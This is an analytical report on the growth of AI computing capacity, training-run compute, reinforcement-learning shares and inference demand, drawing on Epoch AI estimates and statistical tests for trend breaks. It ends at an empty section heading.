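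| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384 (276-485) | 1,743 (1,251-2,185) | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420 (214-775) | 1,583 (1,008-2,549) | 3.8x |
| Anthropic | 209 (145-298) | 1,190 (842-1,717) | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248 (124-480) | 996 (606-1,638) | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI | 203 (171-237) | 615 (551-700) | 3.0x |
| Sum of central estimates | 1,464 | 6,127 | 4.2x |

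The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because the company disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and estimates their number by dividing the added power by the power each type of chip needs. By this estimate, OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17x in two years, or roughly 4x a year.

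Growth appears to have sped up from 3.7x in 2024 to 4.5x in 2025, but the data are too rough to confirm this. Since OpenAI rounded its figures to a tenth of a gigawatt, power could have grown anywhere from 2.2x to 4.3x in 2024. A second model, based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending, gives about 506,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.64 million at the end of 2025, which would mean growth of only 3.2x in 2025.

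Anthropic's 5.7x increase is even less certain because the estimates for the two years rely on different evidence. The 2024 estimate is based on reported cloud spending, while the 2025 estimate starts from a memo to investors in which OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic's annual cloud spending rose only 2.7x between the two years, though this may be because much of the new capacity came late in 2025.

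The main difficulty in estimating computing capacity for Google DeepMind and Meta is that the parent company also uses its chips for other things. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% were running and 46% of those were available to DeepMind. The 46% is partly a guess and could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two thirds. The estimate for SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because most of the company's chips are in two well-documented data centres.

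A developer's share of world capacity depends on how many of the chips sold are running. Epoch AI estimates that around 16 million H100-equivalents were operational at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.74 million is 9% of all chips sold, 11% of the 16 million estimate and 15% of the 12 million estimate. Epoch AI thinks the five developers together probably had less than half of the world's operational capacity.

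Faster installation could look like faster growth. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, but by late 2025 it needed only weeks. If the whole industry had shortened the installation delay from two quarters to one, operational capacity would have been about 1.3 times as high without any additional sales, but this increase would happen only once.

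The leading developers' combined computing capacity grew about 4.2x in 2025, while the world's stock tripled. The available evidence suggests similar growth in 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Outside forecasts have OpenAI reaching 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, an increase of 2.6x to 3.2x in power. Because newer chips are more efficient, Epoch AI expects this to increase OpenAI's computing power by about another 4x, which would continue its earlier rate of growth.

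### How long training can outgrow chip supply

If the largest training run grows 5x a year and new chip capacity 2.5x, the run's share of new capacity doubles every year. OpenAI's growth of about 4x shows how this could happen at one company:

5 / 2.5 = (5 / 4) × (4 / 2.5) = 1.25 × 1.6.

OpenAI would have to increase the share of its capacity devoted to the run 1.25-fold each year, while its capacity grew 1.6-fold relative to new sales worldwide, and neither share can rise indefinitely.

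For now, the largest run needs only a small share of the accelerators sold in a year. A run of Grok 4's size, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, needs about 160,000 H100-equivalents for three months at 40% utilisation, or 1.2% of the 13 million sold in 2025. The table extends both growth rates from these figures, keeping the length of the run at three months.

| Year | Needed for the largest run (million H100-equivalents) | Sold that year (million) | Share |
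|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.16 | 13 | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 0.8 | 33 | 2.4% |
| 2027 | 4 | 82 | 5% |
| 2028 | 20 | 205 | 10% |
| 2029 | 100 | 510 | 20% |
| 2030 | 500 | 1,280 | 39% |
| 2031 | 2,500 | 3,200 | 78% |
| 2032 | 12,500 | 8,000 | 156% |

In 2032, the run would need more chips than the whole world sold that year, but the practical limit would come much earlier. If one developer could obtain a fifth of a year's new chips and use half of them for a single run, in 2028 it would reach its limit of 10% of the year's new chips. Doubling that limit would add only one year. Extending the run from three months to nine would cut the number of chips needed to a third and add about a year and a half. Slower growth in training compute, at 4x a year instead of 5x, would also add about a year and a half.

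Faster growth in training compute would bring the limit forward. At 7x a year, the share would grow 2.8-fold annually and reach 10% around 2027. Training compute could therefore grow faster than before without faster growth in chip sales, but not for long.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion by looking at whole companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15-20% of the world's operational capacity at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if their capacity grew 4x a year and the world's grew 3x, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could keep growing 4x a year only if the world's total did too. Epoch AI estimates that AI capital spending would then have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. If chip sales kept growing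 2.5x a year and developers could no longer increase their share, the growth of the largest runs would eventually fall to about 2.5x a year.

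## How large a bend the data could reveal

If growth in training compute had risen from 4.5x to 7x a year in July 2025, the largest run of December 2026 would be only about 1.9 times as large as the old trend predicts. Even a good estimate of a single run's compute can be off by a factor of three, so an estimate for one record model could not reveal this bend. Estimates for many models would help, but developers have published too little about their 2026 models to make them.

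### Testing for a change of slope

To test for a bend without a jump, researchers compare a single straight line through the logarithm of compute with two lines that meet at a date t₀:

log₁₀ C = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − t₀).

The last term is zero before t₀ and adds c to the slope afterwards. Setting c to zero gives the single line. If growth rises from 4.5x to 7x a year, c is log₁₀(7/4.5), or 0.19.

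The joined lines always fit at least as well as the single line, because they can bend to follow noise. The Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC) corrects for this with a penalty for each parameter:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n.

Here n is the number of AI models in the data, k is the number of parameters, and RSS is the sum of squared distances from the fitted line. A lower score is better. The joined lines have two extra parameters, c and t₀, so with 17 AI models they have to reduce RSS by 28% to get the lower score. With 100 models, a 9% reduction is enough.

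Epoch AI used this score in its 2024 study of notable models. The joined lines scored 6 points worse than the single line overall, but better in 42% of random resamples. The best-fitting date for a break was December 2018, with a 90% interval from November 2013 to October 2023. A late break left few models for estimating the new slope, so the interval for recent growth extended up to 107,494x a year. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

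The slowdown among frontier models was much clearer. The joined lines fit better than the single line in every resample, and by 21 points overall even without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. But even with about six years of data after the break, Epoch AI could date it only to between October 2016 and August 2019. Data of this kind could not distinguish a bend in September 2024 from one in January 2025.

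### Why searching for the date overstates the evidence

A researcher who tries many dates and keeps the best one is more likely to find a bend by chance. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, ten independent tests produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%. BIC treats the date as one ordinary parameter, which may be too small a penalty for the search.

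*TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of the research judgement of AI systems and human experts, has a way to allow for this. Its authors tried every release date with at least three models on each side, fitted separate lines before and after, and calculated

F = ((RSS₁ − RSS₂) / 2) / (RSS₂ / (n − 4)),

where RSS₁ is the squared error of the single line and RSS₂ that of the two separate lines. For one of their measures, the largest F was in December 2025. They then drew 1,000 random resamples and searched for the date again in each, so that their interval for the new doubling time included the uncertainty about when the break happened. Fixing the date at 11 December made the interval narrower, at 2.3 to 4.8 months.

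For training compute, a researcher could avoid searching for the break date by setting it at September 2024 or January 2025 before looking at the data. But nobody knows how long either event would have taken to affect training runs, and trying several delays would mean searching for a date again.

### How long a rise to 7x would have to last

From July 2025 to December 2026 is 17 months, so the bend raises the largest run by a factor of

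(7 / 4.5)^(17/12) ≈ 1.9.

Uncertainty about the earlier growth rate already accounts for much of this. Over the same 17 months, growth of 5x a year leads to a training run 1.4 times as large as growth of 4x a year does.

The table shows what it would take for a single run to exceed the old trend by more than its error, for each of Epoch AI's three 90% error ranges.

| Error range, each way | How long a rise to 7x must last | Growth needed to stand out by December 2026 |
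|---|---|---|
| 3-fold ("Confident") | 2.5 years | 9.8x a year |
| 10-fold ("Likely") | 5.2 years | 23x a year |
| 31-fold ("Speculative") | 7.8 years | 51x a year |

Using many models reduces the error, but frontier models also differ in training compute. The prediction errors in Epoch AI's 2024 study imply that a typical frontier model is about a factor of five (0.7 powers of ten) above or below the fitted line. This assumes the errors are measured in powers of ten, which is consistent with the width of the study's intervals.

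Suppose a researcher knows the old line exactly, sets the break at July 2025 in advance and has estimates for ten new frontier models a year. The standard error of the change in slope is then about

s × √3 / (T × √n),

where s is the scatter in powers of ten, T the number of years since the break and n the number of new models. By December 2026, with 14 new models, this comes to

0.7 × 1.73 / (1.42 × 3.76) ≈ 0.23,

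which is larger than the 0.19 that the researcher is trying to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. The next table gives the smallest new growth rate that meets this condition.

| Estimates available up to | Fivefold scatter | Twofold scatter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 19x a year | 8.4x a year |
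| End of 2027 | 8.4x | 5.9x |
| End of 2028 | 6.6x | 5.3x |
| End of 2029 | 5.8x | 5.0x |

With fivefold scatter, a rise to 7x would become detectable in autumn 2028, about three years after it began. With twofold scatter, it would become detectable in spring 2027, but scatter that low would require much better disclosure and frontier models of more similar size. A slowdown is just as hard to detect. With fivefold scatter, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting one by December 2026 only if growth had almost completely stopped in July 2025.

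Real data give similarly wide intervals. For notable models released between February 2022 and May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute grew 4.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites this interval and cautions that most estimates for the largest recent runs are uncertain and informal.

### Biases that more data may not remove

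If every estimate is too high by the same factor, the trend line moves up but keeps its slope. A bias affects the estimated growth rate only if it changes over time, as it can when developers start to disclose less. A commenter on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* noted that compute data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

Few of the latest models have compute estimates in the list behind Epoch AI's trend for notable models. The list includes 22 models from 2025, but only eight of them came out in July or later. Grok 4, one of those eight, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the largest of the other seven took 1.5 × 10²⁵. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are missing. If smaller models with published details make up a growing share of the list, the fitted growth rate will be too low.

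The available estimates are also not independent. Epoch AI estimated Grok 4's compute by assuming the same pretraining as Grok 3 and adding RL worth 10% to 100% of the pretraining compute. Any error in the Grok 3 estimate carries over to Grok 4, so the two largest runs on the list provide little more evidence than one. Estimates from benchmark scores, such as Epoch AI's for Claude 3 Opus, can also share errors if they use the same fitted curves.

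Revisions to old entries can also change the trend. Epoch AI's newer list puts AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the two outliers in its 2024 study, below 10²¹ FLOP, at most a tenth of what Google's translation model GNMT used in 2016. At these values they would no longer be high outliers. Epoch AI must have revised the estimates or changed which operations it counts, so anyone comparing an old growth rate with a new one should first recalculate the old rate with current data.

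Record-setting runs are a poor basis for a trend because there are so few. On the same list, Gemini Ultra set a record of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, and no model exceeded it for over 14 months, until Grok 3 raised the record sevenfold. The record grew about 5x a year over the whole period, but growth would have seemed to have stalled in January 2025 and to have surged a month later.

The time between training and release makes a recent bend harder to see. If developers had begun to scale up faster in July 2025 and their models came out nine months later, only eight months of faster growth would be visible by December 2026. The largest run would then be 1.3 times the old trend instead of 1.9 times.

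The choice of models can affect the growth estimate even more than the bend. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated growth of 3.7x a year since 2010 using its older definition of frontier models (those well above the average for their time), and 5.3x using the ten largest models in the same data. Comparing an old estimate based on the first definition with a new one based on the second would therefore show a large acceleration even if growth had not changed.

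In a small sample, a single model can also noticeably change the estimated growth rate. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fits a line to twelve frontier models and gets 3.51x a year. The paper calls this slope fragile because leaving out one unusually small model, BERT-Large, raises it towards 4.2x. The choice of starting year can also change the slope, as it does for chip sales.

### The data behind the 5x headline

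Epoch AI's dashboard does not give the date of the newest model behind its 5x headline growth rate. A September 2026 summary of Epoch AI's findings gives the same rate and still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The data may therefore not include any larger run from after July 2025, so the headline rate could stay at 5x however large the biggest runs of 2026 were.

Even with complete data, a recent rise in growth would barely change the headline growth rate. Suppose the estimates were evenly spaced from January 2020 to the end of 2026, and compute grew 5x a year until July 2025 and 7x a year afterwards. A single trend line fitted to all of them would give 5.2x a year, which still rounds to 5x. For the headline rate to round to 6x, growth would have had to exceed 11x a year for those last 18 months. An unchanged headline rate is therefore weak evidence that growth has not changed.

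### How Epoch AI tested for faster capability growth

Capability scores are easier to test for a change in trend because anyone with access to a model can measure them. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the 17 models that set a record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit among 5,000 candidate dates for the change was 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The joined lines had a better BIC than a single line (47.0 versus 50.4) and did better in about 80% of resamples.

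This is moderate evidence for a slope that became 1.85 times as steep. For training compute, the same relative change in slope on a logarithmic scale would raise growth from 4.5x to about 16x a year. A rise to 7x would make the slope only 1.3 times as steep, so a similar number of models should provide much weaker evidence of it.

The 90% interval for the date of the break ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. However, the fitted lines have to meet at the break, so they cannot show a sudden jump in scores. If reasoning models caused such a jump, the best-fitting break could come before their release.

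Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) allowed for such a jump. It compared eight kinds of trend, including a straight line, a line with at most one bend, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and several curves that keep getting steeper. The researchers fitted each trend to the early data, measured how well it predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated this. Trends with unnecessary parameters tend to fit noise and predict new data badly, so this method needs no separate penalty for complexity. They also dropped observations to check whether the ranking of the trends depended on any of them.

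The study found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures: the Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (the length of task that a model can complete) and an index of maths benchmarks. On these, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. The line for reasoning models began with a jump in level and was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study could not determine the exact growth rate. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best, but the data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which was too little for a strong test.

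Faster growth in capabilities does not imply faster growth in training compute. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index and GPT-4.5 scores 137. Yet GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about a third as much as GPT-4.5, although the interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. METR also did not attribute Anthropic's faster progress to faster growth in training compute.

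Progress can also come from experiments, and the compute they use is not counted as training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cites a projection that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did.

### Which bends each series can exclude

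The evidence is stronger for data centres and chip sales than for training runs. The table gives approximate limits for a lasting rise in the growth rate beginning in mid-2025.

| Series | Earlier growth a year | Rise that is unlikely | Rise that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | 2.5x | to 4x | to 3x |
| Largest data centre | 3.2x | to 5x | to 4x |
| Largest training run | 4-5x | above 10x | to 7x |

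If growth in chip sales had risen to 4x a year in July 2025, average growth since the start of 2024 would have increased from 2.5x a year to about 3.0x by mid-2026. But Epoch AI's latest average is still 2.5x. A rise to 3x would have increased the average to only about 2.7x, which can't be ruled out given the errors in quarterly sales figures. A modest slowdown is also possible. The installed stock of chips is a less sensitive test because it includes all the chips sold before the change.

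The largest known data centre grew from 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 1,475,000 in November 2026, or 3.2x a year. Allowing for the errors Epoch AI expects in the two capacities, the 90% range is roughly 2.3x to 4.5x a year. The main weakness is that Epoch AI's data cover only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power, so a larger site could be missing. Its figures for electrical power also show no large change in growth. The record power capacity for a single site has grown 2.3x a year since mid-2024, compared with 2.2x for company systems in the earlier study.

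The size of data centres also limits how fast training compute could have grown. A site with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, the size of Colossus 2 in summer 2026, could perform 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a six-month training run with 8-bit numbers and 40% utilisation. That is about 27 times the estimate for Grok 4. If the resulting model came out in December 2026, the training compute record would have grown about 10x a year since July 2025. Faster growth would require training across several sites, a data centre missing from Epoch AI's data, or a large error in the estimate for Grok 4.

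Growth of 7x a year would require a training run of only 7.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026, which a single site could support. No published estimate for a 2026 model is that high, but so many models lack estimates that a run of that size can't be ruled out.

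## How reasoning models changed the use of compute

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, did far better than its likely predecessor GPT-4o on maths and science questions. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, OpenAI achieved this through reinforcement learning, without using much more training compute.

With reasoning models, developers found it worth scaling up RL, which had been a minor part of training. Each answer also took more inference compute, because the model wrote many more tokens to reach it. Customers paid enough for the results, particularly in programming, to help finance more chips. RL and inference use existing chips that could otherwise go to pretraining, while the revenue lets developers get more chips. Reasoning models can therefore slow the growth of pretraining compute while speeding up the growth of total capacity.

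### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to increase training compute about 100-fold with each whole-number version of GPT. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 used an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, about a third as much as GPT-4.5.

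OpenAI has not published either figure, but Epoch AI estimates that it trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40% utilisation and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, this gives 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a middle value of 2.7 × 10²⁶. Karpathy's rule of thumb gives 2 × 10²⁶, which is close. Only the upper end of the 90% interval for GPT-5 overlaps with these values.

Epoch AI attributes the smaller run to the returns on post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including RL. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute improved a model at least as much as tripling pretraining compute. If pretraining costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pretraining costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs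 another $4 million.

With the new methods, developers could also reach the same performance using roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In the same example, this would cut the total cost from $202 million to $22 million. These amounts are only illustrative, since Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 cost slightly less than the $500 million it estimates for Grok 4. The tenfold saving is also a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark.

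OpenAI could in principle have combined the new methods with a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. RL requires many experiments, which run more slowly on a large model because the model has to generate every attempt at a problem. Putting much more RL into a smaller model would have required training problems that OpenAI did not yet have.

OpenAI was also under pressure to release something. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

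Serving costs may have mattered too. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and ten times as much for output tokens, according to the notes in *GPT 4.5*. Epoch AI is unsure how much these costs mattered, because OpenAI could have trained a large model and then used its outputs to train a cheaper one.

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of pretraining data or RL training environments prevented this. It expected post-training to become so large that further growth would require more total compute, and OpenAI was about to receive many more chips. A simpler explanation, that larger pretraining runs had stopped being worthwhile, implies the opposite, that GPT-6 should also have been small.

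The prediction appears to have been right. Press reports about GPT-6 Astra's cluster and training time imply roughly 8 to 10 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is four to five times the estimate for GPT-4.5 and 12 to 15 times the estimate for GPT-5. OpenAI reached about the level the old pattern implied for GPT-5, but 13 months later. The improvement in OpenAI's pretraining loss since GPT-5.3 is also consistent with this.

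The temporary drop distorts growth rates that start from GPT-5. The training compute of OpenAI's main models grew by more than 10x a year from GPT-5 to Astra, but by only 2.5x to 2.9x from GPT-4.5 to Astra. Other developers' leading models show a similar gap between the best model and the largest. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, which implies growth of under 1.6x a year, while the compute of the largest runs grew 5x a year. A series that follows the best models could therefore accelerate sharply when developers return to large runs, even if the trend for the largest runs hasn't changed.

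### How much of training is reinforcement learning

Developers disclose little about how much RL they use. The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1. Epoch AI reports that its RL stage involved generating about 2 trillion tokens. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, the stage cost around $1 million, at a time when leading developers often spent tens of millions on pretraining a model.

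| Model | RL compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | about 20% | estimate from published details |
| OpenAI's o1 and early o3 models (2024) | 1% to 30% | range Epoch AI assumed for its cost estimates |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 10% to 100% | range Epoch AI assumed for its compute estimate |

The much lower shares for Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning are a poor guide to frontier models. Before the RL stage, their developers trained them on reasoning text generated by other companies' models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. The two models could get good results with little RL because they had already learned much of their reasoning from models that other developers had trained.

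OpenAI said that it had used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, which came out four months earlier. Epoch AI concludes that this almost certainly refers to RL alone. OpenAI's chart includes an early version of o1 that had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and scored about 25% on AIME, a difficult maths competition. A model trained with so little compute in total would probably have failed completely.

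In January 2025, Dario Amodei wrote that all developers were still spending little on reinforcement learning, and that raising this spending from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected companies to increase it to hundreds of millions of dollars, which Epoch AI converts to more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

RL compute that grows 10x every four months grows 1,000x a year, which can last only while RL is a small part of the budget. If a developer starts with 100 units of pretraining compute and 1 unit of RL compute, and its total budget grows 4x a year, then after one year RL would need 1,000 units from a total budget of 404.

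| Month | Total budget | RL, growing 10x every four months | Left for pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 1 | 100 |
| 4 | 160 | 10 | 150 |
| 8 | 255 | 100 | 155 |
| 12 | 404 | 1,000 | none |

Pretraining compute hardly grows between the fourth and eighth months, because nearly all of the additional compute goes to RL. After ten months, RL would need the entire budget. From then on, it can grow no faster than the budget, which grows 4x a year. Each tenfold reduction in RL's starting compute delays this limit by about five months.

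If a developer instead gets extra chips for RL and keeps pretraining on its old path, total training compute rises above the trend. Once RL makes up a share s of the total, the total is 1/(1 − s) times what it would have been without RL. At a share of one half, it is twice as large. If this happened over 18 months and pretraining kept growing 4.5x a year, total training compute would grow

4.5 × 2^(1/1.5) ≈ 7.1x a year.

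For a year and a half, this would look the same as a rise in the growth trend to 7x a year, but growth would return to 4.5x once RL's share of compute stopped rising.

RL could also stop growing earlier. Epoch AI notes that developers may run out of suitable problems, and that it is uncertain how well RL works outside maths and coding. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord finds from OpenAI's benchmark results that RL typically needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from longer reasoning with 100 times as much inference compute. He concludes that large increases in RL were practical only because developers started from a very low base, and that most later gains from this approach will come from longer reasoning. If so, reasoning models would eventually add more to the demand for inference than to the size of training runs.

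### How laboratories divide their compute

The largest training run depends on how a company divides its chips as well as on how many it has:

growth of the largest run = growth of the company's compute × change in the run's share.

If a laboratory's total compute grows 4x in a year but the share used for its largest training run halves, the compute for that run grows only 2x. The same growth in total compute would give quite different results if the share changed by a different amount.

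| Change in the run's share in a year | Growth of the largest run |
|---|---|
| Halves | 2x |
| Unchanged | 4x |
| Rises by a quarter | 5x |
| Rises by three quarters | 7x |

OpenAI's final training runs used only a small part of its compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that the company spent $5 billion on research and development compute that year and $1.8 billion on inference. The breakdown is uncertain because the reports used projections for the last quarter and spread some research costs over several years.

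Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that about 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending went to final training runs for released models. This is about 7% of what OpenAI spent on all compute. The rest of the R&D compute went to experiments, generating training data, basic research and other work.

Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 12.3% of R&D compute spending at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model. Final runs may account for a larger share of computing operations than of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

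A final training run also takes up a larger share of a company's chips while it is under way than its share of annual spending suggests. OpenAI probably had about 200,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024, so GPT-4.5 would have occupied between a fifth and a half of them for several months. A company could make its largest run grow faster than its capacity for a few years by giving it more of the chips or more of the year. If the run's share of annual spending started at 7% and grew by 75% a year, it would reach 38% after three years, leaving much less for experiments and customers.

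Serving customers took up a growing share of OpenAI's compute. Epoch AI reports that the company split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, whereas the 2024 estimates imply that about 74% went to R&D. If total capacity grew 4x and the R&D share fell from 74% to 50%, R&D compute grew only about 2.7x. The largest training run could still have grown faster than this, but only by taking a larger share of R&D compute.

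Anthropic moved in the other direction. It published its finances in October 2026 in its S-1, the document that US companies file before selling shares to the public. The table shows figures in billions of dollars from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The figures for free access and R&D are Tom's Hardware's estimates.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
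|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 | 14x |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 | 3.8x |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 | 2.3x |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 | 5.4x |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 | 4.9x |

The R&D share rose from at least 52% to at least 66% even though revenue grew 14-fold, so customer demand evidently did not crowd out research at Anthropic. But "internal use" includes employees running Claude, so the 4.9x figure does not measure the growth of training, or of the largest run. Anthropic also said that customers wanted more compute than it had, so serving costs might have grown faster if it could have obtained more chips.

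### When revenue began to pay for chips

In the first years of the boom, investors paid for much of the growth in compute. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was around $3.7 billion, about half of its estimated compute spending. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 was also half of its compute bill. In the first half of 2026, its revenue was nearly twice its compute bill and it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

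Investors may have provided the earlier money because they expected this demand, so reasoning models may have affected chip purchases earlier than revenue suggests. Companies also order chips long before they arrive, and Anthropic told investors that it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was almost 15 times that of a year earlier, while its compute costs were four times as high. Anthropic would have ordered most of that quarter's compute in late 2024 or the first half of 2025, before most of the increase in revenue.

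Anthropic's newer contracts show a much stronger response. Muppidi and Huang report in *Future in motion* that the popularity of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, left the company short of compute in 2025. Anthropic limited free use, raised some prices and signed dozens of supply deals. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion by the middle of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Many of these contracts run into the 2030s, so the roughly fivefold increase in commitments does not imply an equal increase in annual capacity.

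Planned growth in electrical power is slowing. Muppidi and Huang report that Anthropic expects more than 3.5 gigawatts in 2026 and aims to double this in 2027. OpenAI put Anthropic's power at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so it would grow about 2.5x in 2026 and 2x in 2027. OpenAI expects a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for itself in 2027. Assuming this means 12, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's power would grow 2.5x a year from 2025, down from about 3x a year in the two years before. Computing power will grow faster than electrical power, as it did before, because chips are becoming more efficient.

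### Token demand and the supply of chips

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) examines whether inference demand is outgrowing the chips available. It estimates how many tokens per second the 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce. These chips had about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that all of them run only Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters.

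A chip answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, and its speed at arithmetic usually limits how long this takes. It then writes the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's parameters from memory for each one, so memory speed is usually the limit. Serving many users together spreads the cost of rereading the parameters. For a rack of 72 GB200s serving B users, each with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a simplified version of the model gives a time of

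max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds.

The first expression is the time for arithmetic and the second is the time for moving data. They are equal at 869 users, and adding users beyond that does not produce more tokens per second.

Real systems are slower than this because chips rarely reach their peak speeds. Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs, which implied 65% efficiency for arithmetic and 30% for memory. It also accounted for a common technique in which a small language model drafts tokens for the large one to check. With these changes, it estimated 400,000 output tokens per second for each GB200 rack, or about 11 billion for all 27,000 racks. Adding the GB300s raises the total to 20 billion tokens per second for short requests, but the total is far lower for the long requests that coding agents often send.

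| Input tokens per request | World capacity (output tokens per second) |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4x a year for a model of fixed size. Two proxies for demand, the tokens processed by Google and by all providers, have each grown about 10x a year. At these rates, the ratio of demand to supply would almost triple every year. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage is likely near or already here, especially for long requests, and that the price of using the largest models will rise.

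The estimated levels are weaker evidence of a shortage than the growth rates. All providers together process about 5 billion tokens per second. If this figure includes input tokens and most requests resemble the short ones in the model, only about 570 million are output tokens, far below the capacity of 20 billion. Epoch AI also calculates that programmers who already use AI daily would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second if they all used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. The upper end of that range is eight times the capacity available for the longest requests.

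Tokens processed are also an imperfect measure of demand, because providers cannot process more than their chips allow. The number of tokens they processed could grow 10x while their chip capacity grew 3.4x only if they used smaller or more efficient models, or moved chips from other work. If efficiency keeps improving this quickly, demand for tokens can grow much faster than demand for chips.

Prices and rationing are more direct signs of scarcity. The hourly cost of renting a GPU rose about 30% in early 2026, and Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at peak times. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced in January that it would spend up to $56 billion that year to expand. Customers still wanted more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

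None of these figures separates the use of reasoning models from other use. Google probably produces many of its tokens for short search summaries, but coding agents depend heavily on reasoning, so Anthropic's revenue growth is better evidence of demand for reasoning than Google's token count.

### What would mark reasoning demand as the cause

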